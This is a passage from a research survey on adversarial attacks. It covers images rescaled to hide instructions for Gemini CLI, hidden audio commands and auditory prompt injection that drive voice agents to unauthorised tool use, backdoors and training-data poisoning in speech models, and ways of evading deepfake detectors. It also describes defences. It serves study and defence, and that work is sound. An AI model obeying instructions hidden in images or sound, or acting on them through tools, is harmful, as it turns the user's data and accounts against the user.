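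The theft of calendar data depended on a setting that let Gemini CLI use Zapier's tools without asking the user. According to AllMind AI, a market-news site, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the default configuration, because users have to turn off safeguards themselves. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for the Zapier connection. These statements can both be true, because the connection and Gemini CLI can have different defaults. Google's response addresses the theft, but hidden text can still reach the model when the user has to approve its actions.

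Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, to show users exactly what the model receives, and to require confirmation for sensitive actions. In its view, choosing the least vulnerable scaling method is an unreliable defence. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a talk on the same work at Black Hat Europe (2025), mentions audio conversion and other preprocessing steps as further places to hide instructions.

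Later researchers automated the search for such images. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly altered an image, sent it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the response to guide the next change. Their results give success rates of 87 and 91 percent for two search methods, but their abstract gives 84.5 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for attacks without feedback. For one method, they report an average of 23 rounds but only about 12 queries per attack, although every round requires a response from the model. The study is weak evidence of how well such attacks work, partly because it covers only one model and 20 images and has no comparison with unscaled images to show that scaling caused the errors.

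Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to work text into busy textures such as leaves or woven cloth, then tested 300 images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it in a smaller version. This measures what models can read, so people may still notice the text at full size.

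| Size after scaling | Scaling ratio | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The attack is therefore mainly dangerous where software shrinks images drastically. Models can also detect a hidden instruction without following it. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages that AI agents were using. Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instructions in 68 percent of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the baseline images. GPT-4o detected them in 30 percent of cases and acted in 3.7 percent.

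In a separate test on 100 images, two older defenses, area scaling and a simple median filter, each lowered the success rate only from 68 to 67 percent. They protect against changes to isolated pixels, but the text in these images consists of larger shapes designed to survive averaging. The low success rate at mild scaling ratios also applies only to this kind of image, not to attacks on isolated pixels like those of Trail of Bits.

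Zhao and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. On a set of 70 altered images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent without rejecting any of 70 harmless images. After the attacker adapted to it once, it still reduced the rate from 42.5 to 15 percent on 40 new images. But it has to examine ten versions of every image, and the researchers did not measure how much this slows a system down.

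## Can commands be hidden in speech recordings?

An attacker can alter a recording so that people still understand the original words while a speech recogniser transcribes a different sentence. Researchers in Bochum did this in 2018, but they knew everything about the recogniser and sent it the sound file directly. When they later played such sounds through a loudspeaker, most attempts failed.

Attacks on speech recognisers can use sounds that the recogniser processes but people cannot hear. Image-scaling attacks work the other way round, because the model receives less of a picture than people see.

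### From sound to text

The Bochum researchers attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for speech recognition. They also took apart some of the software on an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi too. A recogniser of this type works in three stages:

1. Feature extraction: The software cuts the sound into short overlapping frames, each about 20 milliseconds long, and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
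2. Acoustic model: A neural network estimates how likely each speech sound, or phone, is in each frame.
3. Decoding: A search combines these estimates with a dictionary and a model of likely word sequences, and returns the most probable sentence.

An attacker therefore has to control a whole series of frames, whereas an image classifier produces only one output. But people can say the same sentence quickly or slowly, so many different series lead to the same text.

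Researchers measure success with the word error rate, which is the number of missing, extra and wrong words divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the attacker wants "unlock the front door" and the recogniser returns "unlock the door", the rate is 25 percent. Extra words can raise it above 100 percent.

### Sounds that people miss

Psychoacoustics is the study of how people perceive sound. The sound level at which people begin to hear a tone depends on its frequency and is highest for very low and very high tones. In frequency masking, a loud tone raises this threshold for nearby frequencies, so a softer tone slightly above or below it becomes inaudible. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides softer ones that follow within a few hundred milliseconds and, to a lesser degree, those just before it.

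MP3 compression uses masking to make files smaller. It calculates the hearing threshold for each moment and frequency band, and uses less data for sounds below it. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where to add noise.

### The attack on Kaldi

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, built their attack on this idea. The attacker first chooses a target sentence and works out which frames should carry which of its sounds, looking for the arrangement that fits the recording best. The next step is to calculate the hearing thresholds of the original recording. The attacker then follows the gradient and changes the sound a little at a time, subject to a limit:

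D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ

D is the level of the added noise and H is the hearing threshold, both at time t and frequency k, and λ is a tolerance in decibels. The method makes smaller changes as the noise at a given time and frequency approaches the limit. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about a Disney building project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

The tolerance has a large effect. These are the results for about 70 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, after 500 rounds of changes:

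| Tolerance λ | Word error rate of the hidden command | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Some noise exceeds the threshold even when λ is 0, because a change at one frequency spills over into its neighbours.

In another experiment, the team ran the attack for up to 5,000 rounds and counted a success only if every word was right. With a tolerance of 40 decibels, the attack failed on 2 of 100 speech recordings, which matches the paper's headline success rate of 98 percent. But that tolerance allows noise at 100 times the threshold's amplitude, so the 98 percent figure doesn't apply to inaudible noise. The worst result, for music with no tolerance, was only 9 failures in 100.

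The length of the recording limits the length of the command. Errors rose clearly when the attacker put in more than about four phones per second. "Unlock the front door" has roughly 15 phones, so it would need about four seconds. Music hid commands better than speech did, with the noise exceeding the hearing threshold by less at every tolerance. When the recording contains speech, the attacker also has to suppress the original words.

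### What listeners noticed

In the first of two listening tests, 22 people wore headphones in a soundproof room and typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59 percent for the original recordings and 12.61 percent for the altered ones. Nobody made out the hidden command, and nobody recognised any speech when the researchers played the added noise on its own.

In the second test, 30 people compared the sound quality of several versions of a recording, and the researchers excluded three of the listeners under the test's standard rules. The rest rated the altered versions clearly higher when the attack had used hearing thresholds, but usually rated the original higher still. The attack therefore hides the command well but the noise less well. A victim would find the noise harder to notice than these listeners did, because the listeners could compare the altered versions with the original.

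### Playing the sound in a room

Schönherr and colleagues assumed a perfect connection to the recogniser, whereas a voice assistant receives sound through a microphone. Walls and furniture reflect the sound on the way, so the microphone picks up many delayed and weakened copies, which disturb the carefully calculated noise. The room impulse response, h, describes this effect. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made a single click. For any other sound x, the recording at moment n is

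x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m)

where the sum runs over the current moment and the earlier ones whose echoes still arrive. An attacker can hardly know h exactly, because it depends on the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and even the people present. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) had taken a first step by designing sounds that still worked in randomly simulated rooms.

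In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) also used simulated rooms, then played the resulting audio in real ones. Their method picks a room at random, with walls up to 15 metres long and an echo that takes up to a second to fade. It picks another room after every ten changes to the sound, so the final noise has to work in many rooms. The idea came from an experiment in which an image classifier mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle from almost every angle.

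The attacker again had full knowledge of Kaldi. The team made 20 altered speech recordings for each setting, left out any that were too distorted to play, and played the others five times each. The table shows how many of the 20 produced exactly the intended command. The columns differ in how much of the echo the simulation included, measured in samples. At the usual 16,000 samples per second, 8,192 samples last about half a second.

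| Reverberation time of the room | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.51 s | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.65 s | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.42 s, with hearing thresholds | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Making the added noise harder to hear also makes the attack less likely to survive a room's echo. When the attacker used hearing thresholds to hide the noise, the attack succeeded only with the longest echo simulation, which required more noise. The attack also worked in three ordinary rooms, but on only one or two of 20 recordings in each. When furniture blocked the direct path from the loudspeaker, no recording worked in the lecture room or the meeting room. One worked in the office with the loudspeaker outside the open door.

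Schönherr and colleagues also compared this general attack with one tailored to a particular room, and concluded that knowing the room is unnecessary. The general version had lower word error rates, but the tailored version had more complete successes for music (2 against 1) and birdsong (2 against 0). For speech, the general version had more (5 against 2). These numbers are too small to settle which version is better, but the general attack did sometimes succeed without measurements of the room. An attacker can also prepare many recordings and use whichever one works best.

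### Removing what people cannot hear

If an attack is hidden in sounds that people don't hear, a recogniser could discard those sounds. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) modified Kaldi to do this in *Dompteur*. Their aim was to make attacks audible to people, though the attacks may still succeed.

Dompteur first deletes everything below the hearing threshold, using the same kind of calculation as MP3. It then removes frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, which matter little for speech. A setting called Φ is the number of decibels added to the threshold, so a higher Φ makes the filter remove more. Unlike the median filter against image-scaling attacks, Dompteur requires retraining the recogniser on filtered speech.

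This retraining matters because ordinary Kaldi had learned to use inaudible sounds. When the team filtered its input without retraining it, the word error rate on normal speech rose from 5.90 to 8.74 percent. With retraining, the rate was only 6.10 percent for the standard filter (Φ = 0) and 7.83 percent for the strictest one (Φ = 14). Restricting the frequencies alone lowered the rate to 5.55 percent.

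The original hidden attack never worked against Dompteur, because the filter deletes the noise the attack relies on. The researchers therefore also tested an adaptive attacker, who includes the filter in the gradient calculation. They used 50 recordings and one command, "send secret financial report", and fed the sound directly to the recogniser.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Level of the speech relative to the noise |
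|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack with hearing thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

A negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech. The paper reports that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average. This figure is the difference between the first row and the row for Φ = 12, so it is based on only two successful attacks. The standard filter, which has almost no drawbacks, stopped none of the attacks and made the noise only about 5 decibels stronger. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12, which raises the error rate on normal speech by at least 1.82 percentage points.

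In an online listening test with 355 participants, people could easily tell attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings. But they heard noise rather than the hidden command, so a listener might mistake an attack for a bad recording. The defence also does little if nobody is near the device to hear the attack. It mainly keeps attackers from hiding commands in sound that people can't hear, and it reduces accuracy by a known amount.

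### Poisoning the training data

Dompteur filters the recordings that reach a trained recogniser, whereas *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) attacks the training data. To make a recogniser of Kaldi's type transcribe one particular recording of "eight" as "nine", the attacker slightly alters some training recordings of "nine" so that the network's internal representations of them surround that of the chosen "eight". The altered recordings keep their correct labels, and the chosen recording needs no changes.

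On a dataset of spoken digits, the attack succeeded 86.67 percent of the time after altering 0.17 percent of the training data, or about 25 seconds of sound. The success rate was up to 73.33 percent in simulated rooms and 80 percent on Speech Commands, a dataset with a larger vocabulary. Listeners still transcribed more than 85 percent of the altered training samples correctly. The attack only changes how the recogniser transcribes a single word in a recording chosen in advance.

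A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any input that contains the trigger. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a backdoor in a speech model that responds to one person's voice and needs only two minutes of real audio. The backdoor alters the transcript, which can then include an instruction for an AI agent to move money.

*SpeechGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that detects inputs with a backdoor trigger and cleans them. Cleaning reduced the attacks' success by more than 90 percent in every case tested. Detection was less consistent. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught all random-noise triggers on one network but missed 16 percent of environmental-noise triggers on another.

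### Neural recognisers and audio language models

In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues described Kaldi's combination of a neural network and a separate search as the state of the art. Many newer recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, are end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sound directly into text. The Bochum researchers expected their attacks to work on these systems too, because the attacks need only a gradient from the output back to the sound. According to *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), attackers can also place a single short sound before almost any recording to make Whisper transcribe it wrongly or return no text at all.

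Audio language models take in sound and text together and answer in conversation, and some can search the web or send email. An attacker therefore no longer needs to produce a particular transcript and can instead try to make the model take an action. This is prompt injection through sound, similar to the attack in which Trail of Bits hid instructions in images.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied an attacker who can alter a recording, such as a song or a meeting, but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. They optimised each recording with many different user requests and tested it on 100 new ones. Across 13 models with public weights, average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do. The attack was much less successful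 on SpeechGPT, an older model that represents sound with only 1,000 different symbols, which leaves the attacker fewer possible changes.

The attack succeeded less often on longer recordings. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the attack on the smallest model succeeded 97 percent of the time. With a ten-minute recording, the rate was 58 percent, because the model's attention was spread over much more sound.

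The altered recordings also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, triggering unauthorised tool use in 58 and 65 percent of trials. Both companies have published the weights of closely related models, so the attackers could prepare the recordings on their own computers. The results are therefore weaker evidence about assistants whose models are secret. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that process sound, video and text. Its attacks reached success rates of up to 96 percent but transferred poorly between models.

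An attacker may not need access to the whole model, though. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) steered Qwen2-Audio's answers with access only to its encoder, the part that converts sound into numbers. The noise they added worked across different recordings and speakers. If several products share an encoder, the same attack might work on all of them.

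*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) studies attacks in which someone plays instructions in the background while the user is talking to a voice agent. It provides a benchmark with eight scenarios and ten attack patterns, and a defence that separates sound sources and verifies them.

### Where masking is still useful

In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) applied the Bochum method to software that removes background noise from speech, as in hearing aids and phone calls. They hid noise in a recording so that the cleaned-up version contained a different sentence. As in 2018, success depended on the tolerance. With full knowledge of a conventional network, the word error rate of the planted sentence was 20 percent at a tolerance of 20 decibels and 137 percent at no tolerance. A diffusion model, which reconstructs speech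 in many partly random steps, was harder to manipulate, with an error rate of 80 percent at 20 decibels. Part of this protection came from the randomness. With no limits on the noise, fixing the randomness in advance lowered the error rate from 47 to 27 percent.

Masking can also protect people. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses it to hide noise in a person's recordings that interferes with software for cloning voices.

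Chen and colleagues decided against psychoacoustic hiding in their attack on audio language models because earlier work had found that simple filters remove noise hidden this way. Dompteur's results support this only for attackers who don't know about the filter, since an adaptive attacker beat the standard version every time. *De-AntiFake* (2025) likewise describes filtering and compression as easy to use but ineffective, and reports better results from methods that reconstruct the speech.

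Chen and colleagues instead make the changes resemble natural echo. This is a difficult case for Dompteur's approach, which assumes that an attack loses its value once people can hear it. Listeners may hear the echo without suspecting an attack.

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes defences for the newer models as rudimentary and mostly reactive. It attributes this partly to the continuous variation of sound, which makes it hard to draw a boundary around safe inputs without damaging useful ones. Checking the model's actions avoids that difficulty. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before it sent an email. The attack that tried to read the user's calendar and email it to someone succeeded 59 percent of the time on this model, compared with 83 and 95 percent on the other two.

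## How are generated images and speech detected?

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that a model has generated or altered to seem genuine. They target people, unlike hidden audio commands, which target machines. A detector is a classifier meant to warn people about deepfakes. Researchers in Bochum have built several detectors and test collections, and the Braunschweig group has attacked such detectors.

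### Traces of enlargement

In 2020 the most convincing fake portraits came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator starts from a short list of random numbers and doubles the width and height of its image several times. Each doubling, called upsampling, requires the software to fill in missing pixels.

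The simplest method copies the nearest pixel, so a row with brightness values 10, 14, 13 becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 13, 13. The differences between neighbouring pixels are then 0, 4, 0, −1, 0, and the zero in every second place forms a regular pattern that photographs don't have. Smoother methods and later layers of the network blur the pattern until people can't see it, but traces remain at regular intervals across the image.

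The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, makes these traces visible. Like the spectrum that reveals image-scaling attacks, it describes an image as a sum of waves. For a row of N pixels with brightness I(x), the strength of wave k is

D(k) = w(k) · Σ I(x) · cos[π/N · (x + ½) · k]

where the sum runs over all pixels and w(k) is a scaling constant. If the brightness rises and falls in step with the wave, the products add up, and otherwise they mostly cancel. Low values of k stand for broad gradients and high values for fine detail. For a whole image, the software transforms the columns and then the rows. In photographs, the strength falls off smoothly towards the fine details.

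In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues averaged the discrete cosine transform of 10,000 images from each of several generative adversarial networks (GANs) and found grid-like patterns that photographs lacked. To test whether upsampling was the cause, the Bochum team trained three versions of StyleGAN with different upsampling methods. Smoother methods produced weaker patterns.

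They then trained one linear classifier on pixels and another on DCT values. Half of the test images were real, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Images | Accuracy on pixels | Accuracy on DCT values |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 75.8% | 100% |
| Bedrooms, 256 × 256, copied pixels | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Bedrooms, 256 × 256, light smoothing | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Bedrooms, 256 × 256, stronger smoothing | 52.6% | 84.2% |

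The bedroom images were harder to classify, partly because smaller images are doubled in size fewer times during generation. A neural network that used discrete cosine transform (DCT) values still classified all of them correctly.

Frank and colleagues gave a small network the harder task of deciding whether a bedroom picture was real and, if not, which of four GANs had made it. The network was right 99.6 percent of the time on clean images. Images on the internet have usually been processed in some way, so the researchers then altered about half of the pictures to simulate this.

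| Alteration | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images too |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| JPEG compression | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Blur | 61.4% | 93.6% |
| Noise | 49.0% | 89.6% |

Accuracy on the altered images is lower than these figures, because half of the test images were untouched. An accuracy of 49 percent implies that the network misclassified nearly every noisy image, including genuine photographs that it must have attributed to a GAN. Training on altered images restores most of the lost accuracy if the developer anticipates the alteration. It does not protect against adversarial examples, which Carlini and Farid used to evade the classifier soon afterwards.

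### Synthetic speech

Speech generators leave traces too. Most use one model to turn text into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, and a second model, the vocoder, to turn the spectrogram into sound. *WaveFake* (Frank and Schönherr, 2021) collects 117,985 generated clips, about 196 hours of audio, from six vocoder designs: MelGAN, two variants of it, Parallel WaveGAN, HiFi-GAN and WaveGlow.

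To make most of the fake clips, each vocoder rebuilt genuine recordings from their spectrograms. Each of these fakes therefore has a genuine counterpart with the same words and voice, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or the speaker. The recordings came from one English speaker and one Japanese speaker. A further set contains new English sentences read by a complete text-to-speech system. The vocoders' output differed from the originals mainly at high frequencies, in ways that listeners generally couldn't hear.

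Frank and Schönherr tested two kinds of detector. The older kind, a Gaussian mixture model, builds one statistical description of genuine speech and one of fake speech, then checks which fits a clip better. The other, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the sound wave. They measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50 percent.

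To see how the detectors coped with an unfamiliar generator, the researchers trained them on all vocoders but one and tested them on the missing one. The mixture model's error rate ranged from 1.3 to 22 percent, and RawNet2's from below 1 to about 20 percent. They failed on different generators:

| Vocoder missing from training | Mixture model | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 4.7% | 19.6% |
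| MelGAN | 22.0% | 0.8% |

MelGAN was partly familiar because the training data still included a larger version of it. The mixture model also had trouble with MelGAN when it trained only on MelGAN, with an error rate of 14.8 percent.

Detection was less reliable with a new speaker and language. On the Japanese clips, RawNet2's error rate varied between 0 and 99.6 percent, depending on which vocoder was missing from the English training data. A rate near 100 percent means that it rated almost every fake as more genuine than the real recordings. The mixture model's error rate never exceeded 22 percent. In a simulated phone call it was at most 0.3 percent, while RawNet2's rose sharply. The most accurate version of RawNet2 had the lower average error (4.0 against 5.8 percent), but the simpler mixture model was more reliable when conditions changed.

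The collection covers two speakers and six vocoders, a narrow basis for claims about voice fraud in general, but researchers have kept using it. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), for example, tests detectors on it alongside data from ASVspoof, a series of competitions on detecting fake speech.

### What diffusion models changed

By 2022 the best image generators were diffusion models. Such a model trains on photographs with more and more noise added and learns to remove a little of the noise at a time. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeats that step many times.

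Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, tested existing GAN detectors on bedroom pictures from five GANs and five diffusion models. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best detector caught 99.7 percent of the GAN images but only 25.7 percent of the diffusion images. The detection rate was 1.1 percent for images from the popular text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.3 percent for those from Midjourney 5. This weakness is easy to miss with a more common measure, the probability that the detector scores a random fake bedroom higher than a random real one, which was 91.4 percent even for diffusion models.

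Retraining solved the problem for known generators. A detector trained on images from one diffusion model recognised that model's images almost perfectly. Across families, the results were lopsided:

| Training images | Test images | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All five GANs | Diffusion models | 26.3% |
| All five diffusion models | GANs | 94.3% |

Ricker and colleagues suggest that GAN images contain such obvious traces that a detector trained on them learns little else. Images from most of the diffusion models had slightly too little energy at the highest frequencies and no grid in the spectrum. The final steps of generation add the fine detail and are the hardest to learn, but the usual training objective gives them no extra weight. The one diffusion model with a clear grid was a latent diffusion model, which produces its final image with a separate component.

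### Passing an image through the generator's own autoencoder

That component is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, remove noise from the small compressed version, because this takes far less computing power, and then use the decoder to produce the full picture. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this design into a test that needs no training. They send an image through the autoencoder and measure how much it changes:

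Δ(x) = d(x, decode(encode(x)))

The distance d compares how an image classifier responds internally to the two versions, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels. The decoder can produce only a limited range of images. A generated image already came from the decoder, so a second pass barely changes it, while a photograph loses fine detail. Since the generator isn't known in advance, AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and uses the smallest reconstruction error.

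The test set had 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. AEROBLADE's mean average precision was 0.992, where 1 means that every generated image ranks above every photograph. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it detected between 96.3 and 99.9 percent of the generated images, depending on the generator. That is enough to help an investigator with a single picture, but a website that screened all uploads this way would flag one in 20 genuine photographs.

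AEROBLADE's accuracy depends on the choice of autoencoder. With only the autoencoder from Kandinsky, another image generator, its average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 0.543, close to guessing. Midjourney has not published its autoencoder, but AEROBLADE detected about 99 percent of Midjourney's images using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2, so the two autoencoders are probably similar. Images from a company with a very different secret autoencoder would be harder to detect.

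AEROBLADE is also weaker on simple pictures such as logos, because an autoencoder restores plain areas well whether the picture is real or generated. A conventional classifier by Corvi and colleagues, trained on 400,000 images, did slightly better and was more robust to compression and blur. But AEROBLADE needs only a new generator's autoencoder to detect that generator's images, and a map of the reconstruction error can show which part of a real photograph someone has replaced.

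### Removing the fingerprint

Because each GAN leaves its own pattern in the spectrum, researchers call it a fingerprint. Unlike a human fingerprint, it is easy to wipe off. Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, assumed an attacker who can generate images but can't query the detector or look inside it. The attacker averages the spectra of many generated images G and many photographs R, and takes the difference as the fingerprint F:

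F = mean DCT(G) − mean DCT(R)

The attacker then multiplies F by a chosen strength, subtracts it from the fake's spectrum, and converts the result back into an image. One variant deletes the highest frequencies, another suppresses only the strongest peaks, and a third uses the weights of a classifier that the attacker has trained. The team limited all attacks to the same small loss of image quality and tested them on four GANs and two sets of training photographs. The ranges show the share of altered fakes that each detector classified as natural.

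| Attack | Frank and colleagues' neural network | An averaging detector by Joslin and Hao |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest frequencies | 90–100% | 13–85% |
| Subtract the average difference | 0% | 74–100% |
| Suppress the peaks | 0–100% | 5–72% |
| Use classifier weights | 0–18% | 4–69% |
| Ordinary blur, for comparison | 54–100% | 20–79% |

No single attack beat both detectors. Subtracting the average difference failed completely against the neural network, probably because the network uses logarithms of the DCT values, which give small coefficients more weight. Joslin and Hao's detector was right only 55.5 percent of the time on some unaltered images, so its figures partly reflect its own weakness. Many fakes would have passed without any attack. Wesselkamp and colleagues did not let the defender retrain on altered fakes. Their first tests suggested that detectors working on pixels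 are harder to fool this way.

An attacker can also plant false traces. *SpoC* (Cozzolino, 2021) trained a network to insert a particular camera's traces into generated images. The altered images fooled both GAN detectors and programs that identify the camera model, including ones not used in training.

The absence of a GAN's fingerprint is therefore poor evidence that a picture is real, and camera traces don't prove it either. In principle, someone could also discredit a genuine photograph by adding the fingerprint instead of subtracting it, or by passing the photograph through a public autoencoder so that AEROBLADE measures little further change. An expert who relies on such traces in court should be able to explain who has handled the file and what they could have done to it.

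Some companies embed invisible watermarks in the images their models generate. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an attacker who removes a watermark must also hide any traces of the removal, and cites a study by Evennou and Kijak that found such traces recognisable.

### How well people do

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can spot fakes themselves. It surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each participant judged roughly 30 items of one type of media (speech, portraits or short news articles). Half of the items were fake, but the participants didn't know the proportion. The researchers excluded people who had answered carelessly or at an unusual speed, which left 2,609 participants.

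| Average accuracy | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Portraits | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| News text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Almost all of these figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The exception is German speech, and the researchers suspect that the German voice generator was worse, since its samples sounded more robotic. Participants tended to judge what they saw and heard to be real. American participants rated 78 percent of the generated portraits as real, but only 74 percent of the real ones. General trust in others, a habit of thinking problems through, and familiarity with deepfakes influenced the answers.

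The portraits came from a collection whose makers had removed images with obvious flaws, which made the task harder than sorting raw output. However, the generators (StyleGAN2, GPT-3 and a speech system built on HiFi-GAN) are now several generations old, and there is little reason to expect people to be better at recognizing the output of current ones.

### Detection outside the laboratory

Newer generators have weakened the traces that early detectors relied on. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a test set made with GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, which can also produce convincing receipts, documents and screenshots. They report that existing detectors do worse on these images than on older benchmarks, and that small changes to a genuine picture are particularly hard to detect.

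*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on images that have circulated publicly. The researchers collected 600 generated or edited images by following news stories, fact-checking sites and social media posts, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. In one case, someone had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph, and the result was used as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. Balanced accuracy averages the share of fakes and the share of genuine photographs that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50 percent.

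| Type of detector | Number tested | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models that handle images and text | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Similar models specialised in detecting fakes | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Detectors that only analyse the image | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |

All ten image-only detectors did worse here than on older benchmarks. One fell from an average of 95 percent to 60.6 percent. Adjusting the thresholds would not have fixed this, because the detectors also ranked fakes and photographs less reliably. Part of the gap may come from the older test sets, because *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) recompressed the generated images in one popular benchmark to offset a bias.

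Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best result, 79.2 percent. It caught 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the photographs. If one image in 100 were fake, a site that checked 10,000 images would catch 60 fakes and flag about 155 genuine photographs, so roughly three in four alarms would be false.

The general models' lead also comes partly from evidence other than traces of generation. Yu and colleagues compared 126 images in their original posts with cropped versions that showed only the picture. Without the surrounding text, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol detected fell from 62 to 34 percent, while most image-only detectors improved. General models can also use knowledge of events. Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly based on information that the sign survived the fire. Such knowledge helps fact-checkers but is less useful for a forged receipt or a private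 photograph.

These results are for fakes that nobody had tuned to evade the detectors. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) collected 156 image-processing tools that someone without special expertise could use with the help of a language model. The tools came from public sources such as forums and photography tutorials. The researchers applied them to 105 generated images and tested six current detectors. Depending on the detector, the most effective tool got 25 to 100 percent of the fakes through.

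Retraining a detector on a known generator and checking an image against that generator's autoencoder can still work when an investigator has a clean file and suspects the right generator. For images of unknown origin, the general models are the best automatic option in these tests, but they miss about half of the fakes. WildAIGC-Bench identified fakes using the unedited original, a statement from the creator, a generator's visible mark or a published investigation, and did not rely on any detector. When such evidence exists, it deserves more weight than a detector's score.

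## Can explanations of a model's decision be manipulated?

A detector's score shows how suspicious a file or picture is, but not why. An explanation method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's decision. Analysts want these explanations because someone has to investigate every alarm, and many are false. If a malware detector flagged an app mainly for sending text messages, the analyst knows where to look. If it instead flagged the app mainly for using a touchscreen, as most apps do, the analyst has little reason to trust the alarm.

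A linear detector such as Drebin gives each feature a weight, and these weights explain its decisions. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so researchers need a separate procedure to explain its decisions. An attacker can exploit this separation to make the explanation misrepresent what the network computed.

### From a prediction back to the input

The simplest procedure uses the gradient, as many attacks do. The relevance of feature i is

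rᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ

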